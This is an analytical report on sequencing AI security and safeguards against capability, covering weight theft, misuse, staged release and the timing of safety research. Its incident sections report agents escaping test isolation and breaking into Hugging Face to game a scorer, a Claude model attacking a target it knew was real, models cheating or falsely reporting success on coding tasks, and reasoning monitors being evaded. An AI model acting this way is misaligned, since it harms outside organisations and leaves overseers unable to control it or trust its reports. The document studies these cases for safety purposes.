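No leading developer appears to have reached SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, who thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for contributions to their standard, aim for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. They would be unlikely to set that target if a company had already met it. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies.

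Developers' progress at the lower levels is less clear, partly because a company that publishes its defences in detail helps its attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the measures in the first two levels for algorithmic secrets. However, SL2 forbids keeping weights on researchers' own laptops, and the speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that this still sometimes happened, though it would probably become less common.

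Companies' security teams have grown. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey (2024) recalled that Anthropic's whole security team had once been two part-time people, including the speaker. But companies' published commitments were still modest in mid-2025, when Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

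For a broader assessment, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. They conclude that AI companies face threats from states that no single company can meet alone. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority, ahead of any technical measure. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, so their recommendations for more testing need some caution, though the national strategy has less to do with that business.

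No outside attacker has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. However, in 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Attackers have also gained access to source code at large technology companies. Intruders who broke into Google, in a campaign that came to light in 2010, were able to alter its source code, and a hacker group stole source code from Microsoft in 2022.

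The lack of publicly known thefts does not show that the danger is small. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A thief might also copy a model's weights without changing the original file, so the developer might not notice.

Copying through outputs is also hard to establish because companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so signs of distillation in a rival's product do not show whose model supplied the answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek partly to better methods, including distillation from reasoning models. DeepSeek's models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. But the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training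 run, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### A worked example: a lead that a thief can erase

This invented example shows what a developer would need to know before delaying capability for the sake of security. A project is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to keep that lead for the next 18 months. The monthly theft hazard is 3 percent, and a theft would erase the lead. The probability that the lead survives is e^(−0.03 × 18), or 58 percent, so the expected lead is 12 × 0.58, or 7.0 months.

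If the project first spends four months on security and its rival gains four months as a result, the lead falls to eight months, but the hazard falls to 0.5 percent a month. The lead then has a 91 percent chance of surviving, so the expected lead is 7.3 months, which makes the security work only just worth doing.

The break-even delay is the longest delay for which security still pays. If L is the original lead, T the number of months, and h₀ and h₁ the hazards before and after the work, it equals

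L × (1 − e^(−(h₀ − h₁) × T)).

With the numbers above, this comes to about 4.3 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Assumption | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.3 months |
| Hazard without the work is 5 percent a month | 6.7 months |
| Hazard without the work is 1 percent a month | 1.0 month |
| Security only halves the hazard, to 1.5 percent | 2.8 months |
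| Original lead is 6 months | 2.2 months |
| Theft erases only half of the lead | 2.1 months |
| Hazard stays at 3 percent until the work is finished | 3.6 months |

The original example is optimistic because it applies the lower hazard to all 18 months, as though the protection worked from the first day. The last row removes that assumption, and a four-month delay then leaves an expected lead of 6.6 months, which is worse than doing nothing. The second-to-last row also matters because a thief who copies the weights gets one model but not necessarily the ability to build the next.

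Other simplifications understate the value of security. The example ignores the harm a thief could do with the model, and it counts benefits for only 18 months, although a secure data centre would go on protecting later models. Over 36 months, the break-even delay rises to 7.1 months. Any estimate of the real hazards could be several times too high or too low, so the calculation cannot settle whether a given project should wait.

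The delay in the formula is the lead a project loses, which can be much less than the time the security work takes. If separate teams spend three years on chips, buildings and vetting while the researchers continue capability work, the project may lose only a few weeks of its lead. The case for starting security early is therefore much stronger than the case for stopping capability work until the security work is finished.

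### What strict security costs research

The top security level for algorithmic secrets includes a ban on remote work with those secrets, travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts generally disputed neither the need for strong security nor its high cost, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth it. Some people from conventional cybersecurity questioned measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

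The burden of security depends a good deal on what a developer protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a developer to give its weights level 4 protection and its algorithmic secrets only level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Its researchers could then still talk fairly freely. Software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it reduces the burden further. Protecting weights more than secrets works better against criminals than against a rival state with plenty of chips, which could steal the secrets and train its own model.

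Outside safety researchers would have a harder time getting access to models. Under the SL5 draft, anyone who studies a model's inner workings through its weights must do so inside a weight enclave, which runs only tested and approved code. Only people in the top vetting tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. A university researcher might therefore have to travel to the site and submit every program in advance.

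Brundage expects security to have the opposite effect, since a developer that does not fear theft can let more outsiders in. Both effects are plausible. A planned test, such as checking whether a model gives dangerous instructions, needs only the model's answers, so it could be run through a restricted connection. But in exploratory research, a scientist may write new code several times a day and look at parts of the model that nobody had thought of beforehand. I expect a strict SL5 site to be a real obstacle to that work unless the developer employs people to approve outsiders' code quickly.

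Strict security can also increase secrecy. At level 4 for algorithmic secrets, a company reviews what its employees publish and may plant false information to trace leaks. This would make it harder for employees who suspect a safety problem to speak to anyone outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers as early as level 2, and they take no position on which methods a company should publish. A company could publish its safety research and keep its capability research secret. But if the AI Futures Project is right that most research mixes the two, someone has to decide case by case what to publish, and a security department will tend to decide against publication.

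### Rivals who catch up without stealing

Preventing theft helps less if rivals can soon build the same thing themselves. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) warned that competence in AI was already widespread and that computing power might be what mattered. It cited a model from the Chinese company Tencent that outperformed Meta's largest open model on a broad range of tests. A rival four months behind gains at most four months from a theft. Algorithmic secrets also lose value as others discover them, some within weeks and others only after years.

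The worked example supports this objection, because the break-even delay is proportional to the lead. With a lead of four to eight months and the original hazards, that delay is only 1.4 to 2.9 months. The lag between the best private models and those anyone can download also limits how long security can keep a capability from people who could never train a model themselves.

However, protection against tampering keeps its value when rivals catch up. A hidden backdoor in a model that runs a company's software or a government's networks is just as dangerous if five other developers have equally capable models, and so is sabotage.

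A few months may also matter more later than they do now. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, when a stolen model could speed up the thief's own progress. That is a reason to have SL5 ready by then, even if it isn't worthwhile today because a rival is only slightly behind. Their timeline leaves little time to spare, since they expect the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029 and cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

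## Misuse and unsafe behaviour when capability arrives before safeguards

A model can cause harm even if its developer guards the weights perfectly. Customers may misuse it, or it may break into other people's computers during testing. Both happened between September 2025 and July 2026. The question for sequencing is whether spending more on safeguards beforehand would have prevented the harm in each case.

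### An espionage campaign run through customer accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this activity with high confidence to a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tricked the model into attacking about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

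The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. In one example from Anthropic's full report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If people would otherwise have done all the work, the group could attack five to ten times as many targets with the same staff. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, and the attackers had to check its claims.

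Anthropic had released Claude with safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and was looking for misuse, but it detected the operation late. The company took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It did not improve its classifiers (automated filters that flag dangerous requests) for cyberattacks or start prototyping early detection of AI-run attacks until afterwards. If it had built these defences before release, it would plausibly have caught the group sooner and spared some of the victims. It probably could not have prevented the campaign, since a state group that loses its accounts can open others or switch to another company's model.

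Anthropic says it releases such models because defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone at the same time.

Misuse has continued. A public index of malware research links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 code names of the kind the company gives to hacking groups. This suggests that the 2025 group was not an isolated case, though the number of names doesn't measure the damage.

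### What a careless release would hand over

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this new Anthropic model was the first to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

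A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

An attacker who makes five independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 60 percent per attempt, the chance is 99 percent. These figures are rough because they rest on ten attempts per model, and because a failed attempt in a real network might alert the defenders. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

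The improvement between April and May came from a later version of the same model. A developer that chooses safeguards based on a single test and then keeps updating the model may be relying on an outdated result.

Progress is also fast compared with the time it takes to build safeguards. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. At that rate, if a safeguard takes a year to build, models will be able to handle cyber tasks about six times as long by the time it is ready.

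### Weaker evidence of danger in biology

A large experiment in biology gives some reason to doubt that people always gain dangerous abilities from using a released model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

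Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and they generally got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

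The trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and users' skill with them are both improving.

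Novices gained much more on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so people who learn to use them well may gain more. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and suggests that AI helps considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This may also be why the evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

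On this evidence, safeguards against biological misuse in mid-2025 probably prevented little harm by novices, but developers could not have known that when they released those models. The trial's results appeared nearly eight months after it began, and by then the companies had newer models. A developer that wants such a trial to inform its safeguards must either hold back its model for most of a year or rely on results from an older one.

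### The Hugging Face break-in

AI models can behave unsafely even when no one is misusing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI intended to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online.

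OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports in its technical account that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

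The agents were trying to cheat on their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but expected an automated scorer to reject the way they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had found the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that it was unethical.

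The three outside researchers who conducted the inquiry took no payment. They spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of July, and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say they noted any important removals.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

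| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared system, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
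| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the two incidents |

The most important missing safeguard was a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

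Earlier investment would therefore very plausibly have prevented the break-in. Much of it would have gone on extending an existing tool and deciding who could stop a test, and little on new research. Better isolation would also have helped, but it was less certain to work because the agents used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. Adding those to a test of a model's full abilities would change what the test measures, but monitoring the test would not.

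GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards results. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. Building the safeguards late also meant pausing part of OpenAI's training and moving staff to security and safety, which OpenAI says brought significant cost and delays to its research.

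### Three breaches in misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

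The worst damage came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. None of the three organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

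Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That fairly describes how they began, but it does not fully account for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that its target was real and kept going. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

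Only about one run in 23,500 led to a breach, so spot checks would almost certainly have missed the problem. Checking the internet connections before the tests would probably have prevented all three incidents with little effort. Live monitoring of the test logs would have provided a backup. These incidents are the clearest case for putting safeguards first, but they hardly support a long delay to capability, since the missing check might have taken only days.

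### Why a rule about public release comes too late

The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring safeguards only before public release would not have applied to it. Anthropic's third model was also for internal research. Safeguards added only for release can also leave a model unprotected during its riskiest period. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but it had switched them off for the tests.

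Stricter testing before release can make this problem worse, because it involves more runs in which a capable model without its usual safeguards tries to break into systems. Developers need that testing to learn which safeguards a public version requires, so they should have secure test environments and live monitoring in place before they first give a new model tools and a difficult task, which may be months before any release.

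A rule about internal use could also start too late. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in May, during training. The AI Futures Project's option of barring a model from AI research for nine months after training would not have covered that period. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to require a safety case before the main training run would have applied early enough, if the board had asked how the company would contain and monitor its agents during training.

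### Staged access: who gets a powerful model first

Developers still have the most control over misuse by customers when they release a model. With staged access, a developer gives the model to a few trusted users first and widens access later, so that defenders can prepare.

Independent testers can be among the first to get access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with earlier models. Selected defenders come next. They search their own software for flaws, write fixes and send them to all its users, who then have to install them. Meanwhile, the model's developer can build filters against misuse and see how the first users get around them. The developer widens access when the filters work and enough of the important systems are safe, or sometimes because a rival is about to release something similar.

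Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 together with a cybersecurity project called Project Glasswing, but held back the whole model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company considers the model too powerful for general release.

OpenAI restricted particular abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI promised that within days of the model's first release, ordinary paying customers would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to expand access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

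Anthropic's method is safer if filters are unreliable, but it keeps the model from people who want it for medicine or ordinary programming. OpenAI's method gives them most of the benefit early. However, it depends on filters that can distinguish an attacker from a defender, which is difficult when both ask the model to find a flaw in the same program.

Both methods disadvantage defenders outside the first group. A small software company or a volunteer who maintains free software cannot search their own code with the best tool. Fixes can also show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that install them slowly may be in more danger than before. A private company also decides who receives protection first.

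### Whether defenders can patch in time

A common objection is that a head start helps only if defenders can fix their systems before attackers get equally good models. The time available is probably short. AISI estimates that the best freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Other companies can catch up faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos Preview's score on the first network about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. How much this matters depends on whether the second company also restricts its model.

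In an invented example, the first group given the model has five months before attackers catch up, and needs two of them to find the worst flaws and write fixes. That leaves three months for installation. If half of the remaining unprotected systems install the fixes each month, one in eight systems is still unprotected after three months. If it takes two months for half of them to install the fixes, more than a third are still unprotected. Giving the model to more software makers would do little for those systems, because installation is the slow part.

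The July incidents provide some evidence on patching speed. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about within two days of the outage on 4 July, which is fast, but by 8 July its agents had found another way onto the internet. On 19 July they gained further control of OpenAI's systems through a flaw in the machines' operating system that was already public. OpenAI had not fixed the flaw, despite having excellent engineers and having dealt with a break-in two weeks earlier.

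In Anthropic's incidents, the models got into organisations' systems through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, so early access to a model that finds obscure flaws would not have protected those organisations. They needed the ordinary precautions that AISI recommends, such as regular updates, access controls and good logs, which they could have taken at any time.

These are single cases at a few organisations, so they do not show how fast most systems get patched. They suggest that staged access works best for widely used software whose maker can install fixes automatically, and worst where organisations update by hand or not at all. A developer that wants the delay to protect people would have to measure how many systems have installed the fixes, and widen access based on that figure instead of a date.

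## Whether safety research can be done before the systems exist

Most of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked in their 2026 tests already existed, so the companies could have installed them sooner. But stronger models may need safeguards that nobody has invented yet, and researchers who work on those early have to assume that their results will still apply to systems whose design is unknown today. Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once people have the finished system to study.

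### Ord's case for doing direct research late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 piece by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines when work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. His argument for waiting rests on what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would reduce it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later tools might also have made the work easier. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of similar research done later.

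Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Course setting means finding the right direction and switching to it, which helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means acquiring lasting skills or influence, as a student does by taking a degree at the start of a career. Growth means using labour to obtain more labour, and Ord thought an extra hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. These investments keep their value even if the danger differs from what people expected, because trained staff and money can move to another problem.

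Ord's remaining reason for starting early, serial depth, does support direct research. If a safety problem takes five discoveries that each build on the last, hiring five times as many people will not produce all five at once. He was least certain about this argument, since the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He therefore recommended starting with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct research until later, but with enough time for work that has to be done in sequence. He made an exception for some early research that would show whether a danger was real, win the field academic respect or help it raise money.

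Ord was planning for a long wait, with surveyed experts giving even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. If the systems that matter are only a few years away, they are more likely to resemble present ones, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. Serial depth then matters more, because a couple of years may be most of the time available.

An early researcher could have missed a lot, including the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In 2014, no leading AI system wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so nobody could have developed a monitor for it on a real example.

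### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that Ord's picture leaves out uncertainty about when the danger from AI will come. Only people working now can help if it comes soon, whereas many people will have had decades to work on it if it comes late. Extra work usually achieves less when a lot has already been done, so a year of research now should achieve more if AI arrives early.

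He compared a "soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In his first model, the value of work on the soon scenario, relative to work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

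- how likely the soon scenario is compared with the later one
- how relevant today's work would be in the soon scenario compared with the later one
- how much work the later problem will receive in total compared with the soon one

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these makes direct work on the soon scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as direct work on the alternative, even though they thought the soon scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

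The second model assumes that work done now attracts proportionally more work later, so only the probabilities and the amount of past work matter. The median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates came from five to eight people and varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figure for every ratio and about 150 with the highest. The numbers therefore support only his more modest conclusion, that neither scenario should be ignored. But the first ratio has probably changed since 2015. Someone who now considers the two scenarios equally likely, and keeps the other medians, would get 15 from the first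 model and 3 from the second, and both results would favour preparing for an early arrival.

He argues for direct research now, even if researchers have to guess what kind of AI will arrive and solve the problem only for that kind. For the later scenario, he agrees with Ord that the main value of present work is to attract more people. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model of philanthropic spending from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also supports spending more now.

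A developer can largely follow both Ord and Cotton-Barratt by doing direct research on the next generation or two of models, whose design it roughly knows, and training people for whatever comes after. Their arguments give much less support to detailed technical work on systems many years away.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Researchers can now test Ord's remark about later tools, because AI systems can do some safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, complying with disguised harmful requests and revealing private information. The other models were small, with about two to seven billion weights.

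For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score. It would then post the result for the others to read and build on. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

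The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another scores 30 percent, while one that closes half the gap on both scores 50 percent. If any test shows no improvement, the score is zero. The researchers excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

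For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations as well.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

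The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed or being able to adjust it, while the agents could try repeatedly, and their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The experiment shows that agents can search through many methods quickly, but not that they have better ideas than people.

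The search is cheap, however. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at the project's rate of $150 an hour. Paying people to search by hand for fixes of this kind, years ahead, now looks like poor value.

This also changes Ord's argument for growth. The human participants had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, so someone who enters the field in October 2026 will have that much experience by spring 2029. By then, agents may do most of the routine searching. New researchers will be more useful if they learn to choose problems and check results, skills that probably take longer to acquire.

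### Research whose errors are hard to see

The agents succeeded at problems for which people had already built good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that the most important safety research is different. It divides research into crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but there are others that people systematically misjudge.

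Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to use involves several tasks of the last kind. Researchers can't put a model in a position to cause a disaster and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well it predicts behaviour in more dangerous situations. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want directly, so AI agents may speed up their work more than safety research. Chen and colleagues share this worry, since some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and nobody can test hundreds of fixes for those in a weekend.

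Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to contain errors that are especially hard to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million when the studies are independent, but 20 percent when they all depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false.

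This argument concerns future research, and no experiment has yet confirmed that such errors would survive careful review. But current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. In the Anthropic project, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

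Waiting for AI help is therefore reasonable only if someone first works out how to check that help. Otherwise, researchers will have to trust AI agents before knowing how often the agents are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments for doing this now. One team could hide errors in a collection of AI-written papers while another tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents a completed project whose outcome was published after the agents' training data ends, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusion.

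### Whether methods carry over to stronger models

Chen and colleagues found small-scale evidence that safety methods can carry over to larger models. When they applied the best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the methods still improved results on the unseen test.

They also tested a case closer to what a developer would need, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. The corrected version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

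The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a widely used capability index. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve its score in this audit, so the result may overstate how safe the model became in general. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. Bowkis and colleagues argue more broadly that people can currently test such methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to notice. The methods may stop working once models are stronger and their misbehaviour is harder to notice.

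Monitoring written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a less encouraging case. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor, in September 2026, less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in that better monitoring might have prevented. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

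The monitors still have some use. OpenAI found that Astra could evade them mainly when instructed to in tests, and it suspects that the problem is largely limited to tasks requiring little reasoning. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But a developer relies on a monitor most when a model does misbehave, and a model that can hide its plans in a test might also do so outside one. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent for controlling its own written reasoning, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better control could make it easier for a model to leave out what a monitor looks for.

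Part of the concern is about Astra's looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers several times so that more of the calculation can happen before any words appear. Forkast links this design to the less readable reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about the design's effect on Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

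Gizmodo points out that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper describing this safeguard as valuable but "fragile". The warning did not prevent its decline a year later. Early research can influence later design only if a developer is willing to give up some performance for it, and a company that does so alone may fall behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

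These cases suggest that a safety method lasts longer when it depends less on how a particular model works. A developer can isolate a computer from the internet or log an agent's actions whatever the model's architecture, although a more capable model may find new ways out. The developer can also repeat a training method on the next model and test whether it still works. A method that depends on a feature of the design, such as readable reasoning, can fail as soon as the design changes.

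### When safety research raises capability

Even if early safety research remains useful, it may bring forward the dangers it is meant to reduce. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that also improves a model's performance. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. Evaluations can have a similar effect, because testers who want to know the most a model can do have to find ways to get its best results. Asking a model to think step by step, for instance, greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

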